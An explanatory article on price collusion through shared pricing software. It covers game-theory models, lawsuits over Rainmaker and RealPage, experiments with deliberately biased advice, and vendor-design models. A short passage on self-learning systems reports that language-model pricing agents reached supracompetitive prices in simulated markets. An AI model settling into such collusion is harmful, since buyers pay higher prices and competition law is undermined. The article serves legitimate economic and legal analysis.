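# Collusion through shared AI advisers: coordinated prices, coordinated bids and divided markets

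## Competition, collusion and the shared adviser

A shared adviser is a system or vendor that recommends prices, bids or other market decisions to several competing firms. Hotels, landlords and petrol stations all buy such advice. Software can follow demand more closely than a manager can, and it reduces the cost of setting prices. But rivals who take the same advice may stop competing with one another, possibly without ever speaking. Economists, courts and competition authorities have been considering this possibility for about a decade.

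Several competing casino-hotels in Atlantic City, New Jersey, subscribe to the same pricing program, Rainmaker. Guests who sued the hotels and the software's owner say that the program calculates a room rate for each hotel and updates it several times a day. They allege that each hotel feeds the program its unpublished prices and occupancy, and that the hotels accept the recommended rate 90 percent of the time. They also quote a former executive of the vendor who encouraged hotels to avoid the "race to the bottom" that comes with fierce competition. In July 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit let the suit go ahead in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026). The court had to take the allegations as true at that stage of the case, and it drew no conclusion about how the software works.

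From a guest's point of view, the "race to the bottom" is just competition. How a shared adviser might affect it depends on why firms undercut each other.

### Why rivals undercut each other

Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) begins with two widget merchants in one town, who would both earn more if they raised prices together. Numbers show why they have trouble doing so. Suppose two firms sell similar but not identical products. Each sells 10 − 2p + P units per period, where p is its own price and P is its rival's, and each unit costs 1 to make. A firm that raises its price by 1 therefore loses two sales, one of them to the rival. Its profit is

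(p − 1)(10 − 2p + P).

For any P, the price that maximises this is p = 3 + P/4. If both firms follow that rule, they both charge 4, since 3 + 4/4 = 4. This is the competitive price, because neither firm gains by changing its price while the other charges 4. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. Any higher price is supracompetitive.

If the two firms act as one and charge the same price p, each sells 10 − p units, and profit peaks at a price of 5.5. Each firm then earns 20.25 instead of 18. But each has a reason to cheat, because the best price against a rival who charges 5.5 is 3 + 5.5/4 = 4.375, which earns 22.78.

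| Situation | Own price | Rival's price | Units sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4 | 4 | 6 | 18 |
| Both collude | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 20.25 |
| Firm undercuts its rival | 4.375 | 5.5 | 6.75 | 22.78 |
| Rival undercuts the firm | 5.5 | 4.375 | 3.375 | 15.19 |

If the firms meet only once, the high price falls apart, because each does better by undercutting whether or not it trusts the other.

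When both prices rise from 4 to 5.5, the firms together gain 4.5 per period, while buyers lose 15.75, counting both the higher price on what they still buy and the purchases they give up. Because buyers lose more than the firms gain, economists treat collusion as worse than a transfer from buyers to firms. Dorner (2021) points out in *Algorithmic collusion* that colluding firms supply less than competing ones would, so some of the value is lost.

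The Atlantic City guests also describe fewer sales at higher prices. They say that between 2017 and 2019 the hotels' occupancy fell by 8 percent while room revenue rose by about 22 percent. This pattern suggests collusion, but it has innocent explanations too. In the example, two firms in full competition would also charge 5.5 and sell 4.5 units each if their unit cost rose from 1 to 3.25. Distinguishing collusion from competition therefore requires information about costs and demand as well as prices and quantities.

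In this model firms choose prices, which is called Bertrand competition. In Cournot competition firms choose quantities instead, and prices adjust until buyers take everything on offer. This changes the benchmark. With the same demand and costs, Cournot rivals would each sell 5.4 units at a price of 4.6. Each expects the other to keep its output steady and let its price fall, so selling an extra unit is worth less than it would be if the rival held its price.

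### When a high price can last

Real rivals compete repeatedly, so a firm that undercuts today faces its rivals' response later. Suppose each firm charges 5.5 as long as the other does, and goes back to 4 forever once either undercuts. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a firm puts on next period's profit relative to this period's. A patient firm in a stable market has a δ close to 1.

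A firm that keeps to 5.5 earns 20.25 in every period, which is worth 20.25/(1 − δ) in total. A firm that cheats earns 22.78 once and 18 from then on. Cooperation pays if

20.25/(1 − δ) ≥ 22.78 + 18δ/(1 − δ),

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (22.78 − 20.25)/(22.78 − 18) = 9/17, or about 0.53.

A firm that cheats gains 2.53 now and loses 2.25 in every later period, so even a moderately patient firm does better by colluding. Collusion at a lower price requires less patience. At a shared price of 5, each firm earns 20, nearly as much as at 5.5, and the threshold falls to 0.36.

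If the condition holds, collusion can last once it exists, but the condition doesn't explain how firms would start colluding. Charging 4 forever is also an equilibrium, however patient the firms are.

### What makes a cartel hard to run

Getting there is the first of three practical problems that any cartel faces. The members must agree on terms, spot cheats and punish them.

Agreement is harder than the example suggests, because real firms have different costs and sell many products, and a hotel room on a Tuesday in February is a different product from one on a holiday weekend. A common adviser could ease this by working out a profitable price for each client and sending it as a recommendation, so the firms would not have to negotiate. Hovenkamp, an American antitrust scholar, calls the calculation "child's play" for today's AI tools if they have data on the sellers' marginal cost and how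 strongly sales respond to price. He adds that the answer need not be very accurate for a cartel to be profitable, and the example supports this, since pricing at 5 instead of the best joint price of 5.5 costs each firm only 0.25.

Cheating is more profitable the longer it stays hidden. If the rival in the example takes two periods instead of one to notice a price cut, collusion requires a δ of at least 0.73, so some arrangements that would have held with faster detection fail. An adviser with a live feed of each client's actual prices could detect a cut almost at once.

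Punishment also hurts the punisher. Going back to 4 costs the loyal firm 2.25 a period, so it may prefer to forgive. An adviser could build the punishment into its recommendations by lowering every other client's price at the next update. The Third Circuit had these last two problems in mind when it observed that gaps in communication and the cost of ensuring compliance used to limit collusion, and that algorithms can close such gaps.

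An adviser could do all this, but better information can also make collusion harder to sustain. The court's footnotes cite work by the economists Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker, who found that good demand forecasts make firms more tempted to undercut when they expect a boom. Suppose the two firms learn that demand will double for this period only. The gain from cheating doubles while the later punishment stays the same size, so the threshold rises from 0.53 to 0.69. Clients can also reject an adviser's recommendations. The Atlantic City hotels kept the final say over their rates, so each could still undercut the others.

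### Explicit and tacit collusion

Rivals who solve these problems by communicating and agreeing engage in explicit collusion. In tacit collusion, firms make no agreement, but each prices high because of how it expects the others to react. Dorner describes two firms that independently decide to answer any price cut with a larger one. Once each understands what the other is doing, neither has much reason to cut, even though they have never communicated. Lawyers often call tacit collusion "conscious parallelism".

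Tacit collusion is hard to distinguish from ordinary competition from the outside, because competing firms also respond to price cuts. Dorner suggests checking whether the responding firm sacrifices profit. If the rival in the example drops to 4.375, a purely selfish firm will compete by dropping to about 4.09, which is now its most profitable price. A drop to 3 would sacrifice profit today, and makes sense only as a way to punish the rival and deter further cuts. Such costly punishment is good evidence of an attempt to collude, but its absence proves little, because the milder selfish response is sometimes enough to deter cuts. And when collusion works perfectly, nobody cuts prices, so there is no punishment to observe.

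### Four scenarios

Software can play quite different roles in collusion. The standard classification comes from *Artificial Intelligence & Collusion* (Ezrachi and Stucke, 2017), and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) still used it in *AI and collusion* in March 2026. The classification's four scenarios, which can overlap, range from software that carries out a human conspiracy to software that arrives at high prices by itself.

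In the first, which Ezrachi and Stucke call the messenger, people agree to collude and use algorithms to carry out the agreement. The usual example is online poster sellers. In 2015 the US Justice Department charged a seller who had agreed with competitors to coordinate poster prices on Amazon through pricing algorithms, and in a 2016 case the CMA found that two sellers had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and had used pricing software to do this. In the early 1990s the US government alleged that airlines had negotiated through their shared fare database. An airline would propose an increase by attaching a future first ticket date to a fare, then watch whether the others filed the same fare with the same date. These negotiations could go on for weeks. Existing law can deal with such cases without much difficulty because the agreement is between humans.

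In the second scenario, called hub and spoke, competitors (the spokes) use the same algorithm or vendor (the hub), and their prices align through it. Each firm has a contract with the hub but need not have any contract or contact with the other firms. In testimony to the US Senate, Stucke (2023) described a European case in which an online travel booking system agreed with certain travel agents to cap discounts at 3 percent and automatically cut back any larger discount. The allegations against the Atlantic City hotels fit this scenario, as do those against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to large American landlords.

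In *The Role of Secondary Algorithmic Tacit Collusion in Achieving Market Alignment*, Ezrachi and Stucke (2024) dispute that competition among several hubs protects buyers when a single hub would not. They argue that tacit collusion can arise even when rivals use different hubs, whatever the conditions in the sellers' own market.

The third scenario, the predictable agent, has no common hub. Each firm builds or buys its own program and sets it to follow price rises and match price cuts, knowing that rivals are likely to do the same. This works mainly because the programs react quickly. If a rival's software matches a discount within seconds, the discounter wins hardly any customers and has little reason to try. Raising prices also becomes safer. Ezrachi and Stucke note that firms used to announce an increase perhaps thirty days ahead and wait to see who followed, whereas a program can post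 an increase and withdraw it before customers have moved. In the example, the period in which a cheat can profit shrinks towards zero, and δ rises towards 1.

In the last scenario, the digital eye, there is no human plan either. A firm gives a self-learning system a goal such as maximum profit, and the system settles on collusive prices through trial and error. Nobody agreed to this or perhaps even foresaw it. In 2021 Dorner thought such systems were too weak to collude in real markets and considered shared pricing hubs the more pressing concern. The systems have changed a great deal since then. The CMA points to experiments in which pricing agents built on language models reached supracompetitive prices in simulated markets, though it sees no overall consensus among researchers.

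An increasingly likely case, in which rival shopkeepers each ask the same general-purpose chatbot what to charge, falls between the categories. The shopkeepers share a vendor, as in hub and spoke, but no confidential data need pass between them, and the vendor need not have designed the chatbot to align their prices. Finding out whether their prices align anyway requires experiments, because the classification alone cannot show it.

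### Agreements and high prices

The scenarios matter legally because competition law generally applies to agreements rather than to high prices themselves. Hovenkamp explains that the main American statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, all of which require an agreement between independent actors. Two firms that agree to charge 5.5 have committed a crime, but if they reach that price by watching each other, they have probably done nothing unlawful, even though their customers pay the same.

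The case for this is practical, and few of its defenders argue that tacit collusion is harmless. Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote in a 1988 ruling that Dorner quotes that it is "close to impossible to devise a judicially enforceable remedy". A court would have to order a firm to set its prices without regard to how competitors will react. That order would be odd, because even a perfectly competitive firm has to look at its rival's price to choose its own, as the pricing rule from the example, p = 3 + P/4, shows.

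The UK's Competition and Markets Authority can use a market investigation to remedy coordination without first showing that the firms reached any understanding. Ezrachi and Stucke discuss an American statute against unfair practices that also does not require an agreement, though the Federal Trade Commission has had little success with it in cases of this type.

A shared adviser reduces Breyer's difficulty because it gives a court specific conduct to forbid. A judge cannot tell a hotel to ignore its competitors, but can tell a software vendor to stop using one hotel's private data to price another's rooms. The agreement is also easier to find, up to a point, because every client has signed a contract with the vendor. But that contract is between a buyer and a seller of software, and an American court needs an agreement among the hotels themselves to treat the arrangement as price-fixing among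 rivals.

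## How shared pricing software turns rivals' data into recommendations

An adviser can coordinate its clients only if it knows what they are doing and they take its advice. Lawsuits describe how Rainmaker, which prices hotel rooms, and RealPage's software, which prices apartments, allegedly meet both conditions. Most of the detail comes from the plaintiffs, and the companies dispute important parts of it.

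In this section, pooled data means non-public information from several competitors that one adviser combines. Adoption is a firm's decision to use an adviser, and acceptance is its decision to follow a particular recommendation. For example, a hotel can adopt a pricing program and then reject most of its recommendations.

### Rainmaker

According to the Atlantic City guests, whose complaint the Third Circuit summarises, Rainmaker is integrated directly into each hotel's pricing and occupancy systems, so it continuously receives current room rates and occupancy without anyone at the hotel having to send them. The program allegedly analyses this data together with the same data from the other subscribing hotels, forecasts demand from individual guests and large groups, and calculates a rate for each hotel. The rate then goes straight into the hotel's system.

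Recommended rates therefore take effect unless a manager steps in, although both sides agree that the hotels have the final say. The guests allege that Cendyn, the vendor, made overriding a rate awkward. They say that only select staff had permission, that those staff were supposed to use it only in times of "need and extreme circumstances", and that Cendyn scored each hotel on how often it happened. The guests' figure of 90 percent acceptance is consistent with that design.

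The account is weakest on how the software turns the hotels' data into a rate. A trial court dismissed the suit in 2024, partly because it found no allegation that Cendyn pooled the hotels' data. The Third Circuit read the complaint differently and thought it unreasonable to expect guests to explain proprietary software before they had access to evidence. If Rainmaker uses each hotel's private data only to price that hotel's rooms, it is a fairly ordinary forecasting tool with several clients in one city. An outsider who could see only the incoming data could not tell whether the software pooled it.

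### What RealPage collected

Much more detail is available about RealPage, because government lawyers quote its internal documents and its clients' testimony. The main source is the Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), an amended complaint against the company and six large landlords. RealPage agreed to settle in November 2025, before the claims went to trial. The account below is the department's and describes the software as it was before the settlement.

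RealPage sold three pricing products. YieldStar and its successor, AI Revenue Management (AIRM), used rivals' private data. Lease Rent Options relied mainly on what clients typed in about their competitors. In 2018 RealPage told clients of Lease Rent Options that it could not fill in their competitors' rents for them, because that "could be considered price collusion". The Justice Department argues that YieldStar and AIRM did exactly what RealPage had told those clients it could not do.

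Every night, YieldStar and AIRM collected data on each client's leases: the rent after discounts, the length of the lease, whether it was still in effect, and the layout and amenities of the apartment. They also collected the number of people who had visited or applied. The rent a tenant pays after a discount such as a free month is private, unlike the advertised rent, which anyone can look up, and landlords don't advertise renewal rents.

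The pool also included data from many landlords who didn't use the pricing software, so a landlord who set rents by hand could still be supplying data for a competitor's recommendations. RealPage collected data from clients of its other products, such as its property management system, and through more than 50,000 phone calls a month to landlords. By the department's count, it had data on over 16 million apartments and priced about 3 million of them with YieldStar and AIRM.

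### From leases to a rent

RealPage trained AIRM's models on millions of past leases, applications and renewals. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the settlement, names three models. AI Demand predicts how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for an apartment in a given building. AI Supply I predicts how likely a current tenant is to renew before the landlord has approved a renewal rent, and AI Supply II predicts this after the rent is approved. RealPage retrained its models three or four times a year and applied largely the same learned parameters to every client in the country.

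The software then worked through each floor plan, meaning a group of similar apartments in one building, every night:

1. It chose a set of peer buildings, which were usually nearby and had similar layouts and rents. From their signed leases it calculated a market range, running from a smoothed minimum rent to a smoothed maximum.
2. It forecast vacancies and applications, and compared the building's actual leasing with the forecast. If leasing was ahead or behind, it recommended a new rent.
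3. If leasing was on track but the peers' range had moved up, it recommended an increase anyway, so that the floor plan kept its position in the range.
4. It estimated how many leases the building would gain or lose at each possible rent, again using peers' private data, and used this to decide how large the change should be.
5. Once a property manager had entered a rent for the floor plan, it calculated a price for each apartment, depending on the view, how long the apartment had been empty, the move-in date and the length of the lease.

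Keeping a floor plan's position in the market, as in step 3, is often harmless, because competing landlords also charge more when demand rises everywhere. It becomes a problem when a rival raises its price for no good reason. In the two-firm example from the introduction, a competing firm's best response to a rival's price P is p = 3 + P/4, so if the rival raises its price by 1, the firm should raise its own by only 0.25. A firm that keeps its position raises its price by the full 1. If both firms do this, prices don't return to the competitive level of 4, and one firm's mistake can become the new market rate. The department alleges a feedback effect of this kind, and quotes a RealPage executive who noticed in 2020 that trends at client buildings and their peers were "eerily similar". The forecasts in step 2 presumably limited the effect, because when a rent drives tenants away, the drop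 in leases soon appears in the data.

The choice of comparison buildings could also affect the recommendations. One client asked why the software was comparing its building with others more than 100 miles away when there were suitable ones within five miles. According to the department, RealPage answered that without the distant buildings the client would be at the top of its market, making it harder for the software to recommend rent increases.

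As part of the last step, the software adjusted rents for lease expirations. If too many leases end in the same month, landlords have to fill many apartments at once and rents tend to fall. The software therefore raised the rent on new leases that would end in a month with many expirations, but never lowered it for leases ending in other months. If a setting that RealPage recommended was turned on, the software also counted competitors' expiring leases. It made this adjustment whether or not the manager had accepted the floor plan rent, so even a landlord who overrode every recommendation could have charged rents that reflected its rivals' private data.

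### Features that limited price cuts

RealPage also built in rules that could override the model's answer. Under the simplest rule, the software could recommend that an expensive building lower its rent, but it never recommended a rent below the market minimum. It would, however, recommend rents above the market maximum.

Another rule, revenue protection, lowered a building's target occupancy instead of its rent when demand looked too weak to meet the target. Clients could not turn it off. In June 2023 a landlord with many apartments to fill complained that "something in your model is broken", because rents were barely falling in the busy summer season. RealPage explained that the model predicted more revenue from fewer leases at higher prices. When a floor plan reached its target, the software treated it as sold out, even if apartments were still empty, and recommended the highest rent among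 the building's peers. Before 2022 it had recommended 95 percent of the building's own highest recent rent.

The most lopsided rule, called the governor, recommended the day's best price if it was expected to bring in more revenue than the day before, and the recent average price if it was expected to bring in less. Suppose the recent average is $2,000, and the best price is $2,040 on a good day and $1,960 on a bad one. The software would recommend $2,040 and $2,000, which average $20 more than the best prices, even though the market hasn't risen or fallen overall.

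A landlord who isn't colluding might want some of these rules. Leasing fewer apartments at a higher rent makes sense for any landlord whose tenants have few alternatives, and a manager who panics may cut rents too far. The governor is harder to explain this way, because ignoring daily noise would be as good a reason to skip some increases as to skip some cuts. The department also alleges that the rules could work against an individual landlord's interest. A landlord would have more reason to accept this if its competitors were keeping their rents up too.

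RealPage (2024) replies that its software recommends rent increases, decreases or no change, depending on each property's objectives. It also says the software never recommends keeping vacant apartments off the market, and that its clients have lower vacancy rates than the national average. Both sides may be right about vacant apartments, because a landlord can offer every apartment for rent at a price that leaves some empty. The low vacancy rates are better evidence for RealPage, though the fair comparison would be with similar buildings that don't use the software.

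### Training data and live data

The Department of Justice treats the data RealPage used to train its models ("model training") differently from the data its software used to compute a particular rent ("runtime operation"). In the two-firm example, each firm sells 10 − 2p + P units, where p is its own price and P is its rival's. During training, an adviser would learn the numbers in that formula, such as the two sales a firm loses when it raises its price by 1. At runtime, the adviser would insert the rival's current price and calculate a recommendation.

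A landlord could learn a good deal from year-old leases about how tenants respond to rents, without learning what the building across the street will charge this week. Live private data reveals that directly. It also exposes a hidden discount by the next morning, and collusion is easier to sustain when firms notice price cuts quickly. Following this reasoning, the proposed settlement generally bars the use of rivals' private data at runtime but allows training on such data once it is at least twelve months old.

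Even a model trained on old data can align prices, because clients whose rents all come from the same learned parameters will tend to react to the same event in the same way. The department argues that this made it easier for landlords to predict one another's pricing. A model that also learned local detail might reproduce the going rent in one neighbourhood, which would be close to giving clients their rivals' rents.

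When a building had too little history of its own, RealPage used the private records of a similar building, which it called a surrogate, to estimate how tenants would respond to a change in rent. Competing buildings with the same surrogates would have had nearly the same estimated demand and so received similar prices. One of the country's largest landlords used surrogates at over 80 percent of its properties.

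RealPage says clients can remove non-public competitor data from their recommendations, according to the University of Florida. That would remove the live data but presumably would not change what the models had already learned from everyone's leases.

### Declining a recommendation

Landlords' property managers had to review the day's recommendations by 9:30 each morning. A manager could accept a recommendation, keep the previous day's rent or enter a different one. The Department of Justice alleges that RealPage made accepting much easier than rejecting. A manager could accept the recommendations for every floor plan at once, but had to reject them one by one and write a business reason for each, and preferring another price did not count. A pricing advisor, usually a RealPage employee, then reviewed the rejections and took any disagreement to the manager's boss.

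Landlords could skip the daily review by switching on automatic acceptance. By default, the feature accepted changes of up to 3 percent a day and 8 percent a week, and landlords could adjust these limits. RealPage trained its advisors to persuade reluctant clients to switch it on with limits of zero, so that it accepted nothing. The advisor then only had to persuade the client to widen the limits.

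RealPage says that its clients always have complete discretion and that it never punishes them for declining a recommended price. The department's account doesn't show any landlord being forced to accept one. But property managers have other work to do in the morning, and small obstacles to declining can have a large effect on a decision they make every day.

The two sides also disagree about how often landlords accepted the software's recommendations. The attorney general of Washington, D.C., alleged that they accepted more than 90 percent, while RealPage says the rate is below 50 percent for new leases, Multifamily Dive reported. In another filing, RealPage and several landlords objected that the government had dropped the words "up to" from a figure of up to 80 to 90 percent, according to Bisnow's *RealPage, Landlords Say DOJ Trying To Improperly Expand Antitrust Law*.

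Part of the disagreement is about what counts as accepting a recommendation. RealPage counts a recommendation as accepted if the final rent is within 1 percent of it. By that measure, the Department of Justice found an average acceptance rate of 40 to 50 percent for new leases between January 2017 and June 2023. Nearly 60 percent of final rents were within 2.5 percent of the recommendation, and more than 85 percent were within 5 percent.

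The 85 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. If most recommended changes were smaller than 5 percent, a manager who ignored the software and kept yesterday's rent would usually have landed within 5 percent as well. The 1 percent measure can understate acceptance, because it counts a manager who accepts most of a large increase as having rejected it. It would be more useful to know whether managers turned down recommended cuts as often as recommended increases. Even a true acceptance rate of 90 percent wouldn't establish collusion, since firms also accept good competitive advice.

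RealPage's clients could also talk to each other directly. The company held monthly meetings of users, many of them competitors. The department describes a May 2021 meeting where representatives of fifteen landlords posted their planned renewal increases and discounts in the group chat over about fifteen minutes. One wrote, "Are we deciding as a group to remove hesitation?" In late 2022, after press coverage of the software, RealPage began telling participants not to discuss prices or anything that might affect prices. Landlords also allegedly exchanged similar information by phone and email without RealPage's help.

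These conversations strengthen the case against the landlords, but they make it harder to tell from the case what effect the software had. If rents rose together in 2021, the cause could have been the algorithm, the conversations or the recovery from the pandemic.

### Do people follow collusive advice?

An experiment can separate the effect of advice from the effect of conversation, because the researcher controls both. In *Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets*, Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues (2025) had people in the UK play rival firms online, without any way to communicate. Some players received advice from an algorithm, and the researchers had biased some of this advice towards collusion without telling the players.

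In the first experiment, on pricing, 107 participants played ten periods in groups of three that changed each period. Each player chose a price between 10 and 100. The player with the lowest price earned that amount, and the other two earned nothing. Since players always gain by undercutting each other, the competitive price is 10. Some players got private recommendations that differed from person to person, others saw one recommendation shared by everyone in their group of three, and a control group got no advice. The recommendations averaged 55.

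Players with private advice set starting prices of about 37, compared with 31 in the control group. This difference is statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in the predicted direction alone. Shared advice did not raise starting prices. Prices then fell in both advised groups, levelling off at roughly 20 with private advice and 17 with shared advice. The control group stayed around 33, mostly because a few players kept setting very high prices. After ten periods, prices were, if anything, lower with collusive advice than without it.

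The advice still had some influence as a price ceiling. Players with private advice priced above the recommendation only 3.6 percent of the time, compared with the roughly 10.8 percent the researchers would have expected if players had ignored it.

This test made it hard for collusive advice to work, because the winner took everything and players could not reward or punish a rival they might not meet again. Hotels and landlords, by contrast, lose only some customers when they charge slightly more than their neighbours, and they compete with the same neighbours for years.

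The second experiment was closer to that situation in some ways. Its 129 participants played in fixed groups of three for 25 periods and chose quantities instead of prices. The market price was 100 minus the group's total output, and each unit cost 1 to make. In equilibrium each firm produces 24.75 units, but the three firms together earn the most if each produces 16.5. After the first period, the honest advice was the most profitable response to what the player's rivals had just done, plus a little random noise. The collusive advice was the same calculation minus 8.25 units, the difference between 24.75 and 16.5.

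The table gives quantities and profits at the end of the experiment, according to the researchers' fitted trends. The prices follow from the quantities.

| Advice | Quantity per firm | Market price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 17 | 435 |
| Shared, honest | 27.4 | 18 | 448 |
| Private, honest | 24.9 | 25 | 591 |
| Private, collusive | 21.5 | 36 | 701 |
| *Equilibrium* | *24.75* | *25.75* | *613* |
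| *Highest joint profit* | *16.5* | *50.5* | *817* |

This time the collusive advice had a lasting effect. Players who received it ended up producing less than any other group, and covered about 40 percent of the distance from equilibrium to full collusion. That may understate how well the advice worked, because even following it exactly would not have produced full collusion. If two rivals each produce q, the biased recommendation is (99 − 2q)/2 − 8.25. If everyone follows it and output settles down, each player produces 20.6, only slightly less than the players actually produced. Individual decisions still missed the recommendation by about 6.5 units at the end, even though the group's average output was close to the level the advice implied.

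Honest private advice also raised the price, from 17 to 25, because players without advice produced more than was in their own interest. That increase is nearly half of the price gap between no advice and collusive advice. Comparing the market before and after adoption would therefore have shown higher prices and profits even without collusion. The same could happen when landlords who used to set rents too low adopt competent software.

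It is hard to say why collusive advice lasted in one experiment and not in the other. Rebholz and colleagues cite earlier work in which price competition was more prone to collusion than quantity competition, the opposite of what happened here. But they changed several things at once between the experiments: the groups stayed together, the game was longer, mistakes cost less, and the advice adapted to what players did. The participants were members of the public playing for small bonuses. A professional revenue manager might notice biased advice sooner, or might have to explain to a boss why they overrode it.

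Private advice influenced people more than shared advice in both experiments. One explanation the researchers consider is that a shared recommendation lets each player see exactly what to undercut. Another is that people trust advice more when it is labeled "individualized", as the private advice was here. In the second experiment, the private advice was also better tailored to the player. Nobody in that experiment received shared collusive advice, so only the price experiment compares private and shared collusive advice. Rainmaker and RealPage's software are both closer to the private version, since each client gets its own price and does not see what its competitors were told to charge.

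## What an adviser gains by recommending high prices

Each client sees only its own recommendation, so the vendor decides how its clients' prices fit together. Economic models suggest that if the vendor and its clients are colluding, the vendor gains by setting those prices high, because richer clients can pay more for its software. If they all act independently, the vendor may earn more by leaving the average price at the competitive level.

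### A vendor selling to independent firms

*The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm* (Harrington and Ortner, 2025) models a vendor that cares only about its fees. Each firm decides for itself whether to subscribe and whether to follow the recommended prices, and has no agreement with its competitors.

The firms sell in many market segments, such as different neighbourhoods. In each segment a firm sells

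a − bp + dP

units, where p is its own price, P is its rivals' average price, and a is the strength of demand. Each unit costs c to make. A firm without the software knows only that demand averages μ, so it charges the same price everywhere. Its most profitable price is (μ + bc + dP)/(2b), and if every firm follows that rule, they all charge

(μ + bc)/(2b − d).

The values b = 2, d = 1, c = 1 and μ = 10 give the example from the introduction with more firms, and the competitive price is again 4.

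Now suppose that a is 8 in half the segments and 12 in the other half, and that the vendor's software can tell which is which. Competing firms that each had equally good software of their own would charge 3.33 in the weak segments and 4.67 in the strong ones. Harrington and Ortner use this as their benchmark because it separates the effect of good software from the effect of sharing it. If one vendor serves every firm and its clients must follow its advice, it sets prices of 3 and 5. The average price is 4 in both cases, so the vendor does not raise the average price above the competitive level.

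The vendor can't charge a firm more than the firm gains by subscribing, which is a client's profit before the fee minus the profit of a firm that stays out. At prices of 3 and 5, a client earns an average of 19 per segment before the fee. A firm that stays out and charges 4 everywhere earns 18, so the vendor can charge up to 1.

If the vendor added 0.5 to every price, its clients would each earn 20.25. But a firm that did not subscribe could undercut them all and earn 19.53, so the highest possible fee would drop to 0.72. At the prices that maximise the firms' joint profit, 4.5 and 6.5, a client would earn 21.25 and an outsider 22.78, so the vendor would have to pay firms to subscribe.

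Spreading prices around the same average avoids this drawback. An outsider can't tell strong segments from weak ones, so it can respond only to the average price, which hasn't changed. The vendor also accounts for the customers that each client's high price in a strong segment sends to the other clients, which a firm designing its own software would ignore. Raising the price from 4.67 to 5 in strong segments earns each client an extra 1.11 there. Cutting it from 3.33 to 3 in weak segments loses 0.89, but keeps the average at 4, so outsiders have no higher average price to exploit.

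Buyers can be worse off even when the average price is unchanged, because they pay the higher price where they buy the most. In the example, buyers' surplus (the most they would pay, minus what they do pay) is 20 per firm in the average segment when every price is 4. It falls to 18.89 if each firm has its own software and to 18.5 if they share the vendor's. Matching prices to demand therefore accounts for 1.11 of the 1.5 loss, and sharing the software accounts for the other 0.39.

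### Clients who can refuse

Clients in the example would rather not follow the advice exactly. A client does best by charging 4.75 in a strong segment where all the other clients charge 5, and 3.25 in a weak segment where they all charge 3. In response, Harrington and Ortner's vendor permanently cuts off any client that departs from a recommendation.

That threat works only if the service is worth more to the client than it costs. If the vendor charged the full 1, a client would lose nothing by being cut off, so it would ignore the advice whenever doing so was more profitable. The vendor therefore has to leave its clients some profit and make its advice less extreme. How much less extreme depends on δ, which measures the firms' patience.

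| Who sets the prices | Weak segments | Strong segments | Average price | Vendor's fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that can't see demand | 4 | 4 | 4 | – |
| Firms with their own software | 3.33 | 4.67 | 4 | – |
| Vendor, clients may refuse (δ = 0.5) | 3.18 | 4.82 | 4 | 0.94 |
| Vendor, clients may refuse (δ = 0.9) | 3.04 | 4.96 | 4 | 0.99 |
| Vendor, clients must follow | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Cartel maximising joint profit | 4.5 | 6.5 | 5.5 | – |

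If clients are fairly patient, their right to refuse the vendor's recommendations changes almost nothing. The vendor would have to recommend 3.33 and 4.67, the prices clients would have chosen with their own software, only if clients cared solely about the current period.

The model is less convincing about how real clients behave, because it assumes that every client follows every recommendation. Harrington and Ortner acknowledge that some real clients, including RealPage's, regularly override the recommendations they receive, and say that a better theory is needed. They also assume that each firm pays too little in fees to matter, so the vendor loses almost nothing by cutting one off. But cutting off a landlord with tens of thousands of apartments would lose the vendor a lot of money in fees.

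The vendor can also charge each subscriber more when more firms subscribe. If only half the firms in the example can subscribe and they must follow the advice, the vendor can charge each of them 0.67 instead of 1. A vendor that tells a prospective client how many of the client's competitors have signed up may therefore be making an honest sales pitch, since the software is worth more when others use it.

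### How far the result reaches

Whether there is a markup depends on how the vendor earns its money. Harrington and Ortner's vendor charges a fixed fee, so it loses when going without its service becomes more attractive. A vendor that takes a percentage of its clients' sales has more reason to want high prices. Online marketplaces typically earn commissions, and INFORMS's *New Study Explores Why E-Commerce Platforms Sometimes Invite—Not Restrict—Third-Party Marketplace Analytics* describes research on them. The research found that a platform gains from analytics that make a market look less competitive than it is, because sellers then charge more and the platform collects more commission.

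The result also depends on what a firm can do without the vendor. An outsider in the model has to charge one price everywhere. If it could buy similar forecasts from a second vendor, it could undercut the price of 5 in strong segments and leave the weak ones alone, so the first vendor's spread would no longer be safe from outsiders. Harrington and Ortner leave competition between vendors as an open question, but they suggest that a vendor with more clients would have better data and might therefore come to dominate a market.

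RealPage's software, as the Justice Department describes it, isn't much like the model vendor's. Its rules against price cuts push the average rent up, which in the model would make subscriptions harder to sell. If the department's account is accurate, either RealPage's clients were not deciding independently or not subscribing was less profitable than the model assumes. Clients may also have valued the rules for an ordinary reason, such as keeping managers from cutting rents in a panic.

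The paper discloses that Harrington had worked for a defendant in private litigation over the use of such a vendor, and that nobody involved in the litigation funded or reviewed the study. The finding helps defendants, but it isn't a new position for him. Harrington (2022), in *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition*, had already studied a vendor that designs software for its own profit, and found no markup when clients had to follow its prices. His work on vendors that do collude is much less favorable to defendants.

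### A vendor that works for a cartel

In a hub-and-spoke cartel, the vendor designs its software to maximise its clients' joint profit. Harrington (2026), in *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel*, compares such a vendor with the traditional hub, a manufacturer that gets its retailers to keep to a suggested price. A suggested price is the same for every shop and rarely changes, while software can recommend a different collusive price for each segment and adjust it as demand changes. The vendor can also use its clients' price data to detect cheating and punish the cheats by withdrawing the service, which spares the loyal members a price war.

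The main result of Harrington's *Hub-and-Spoke Collusion With a Third-Party Pricing Algorithm* is that collusion becomes more profitable as the software becomes more useful. A firm that leaves the cartel can undercut its members, but it loses the software's ability to match prices to demand. The more that ability is worth, the higher the vendor can raise prices before clients start to leave.

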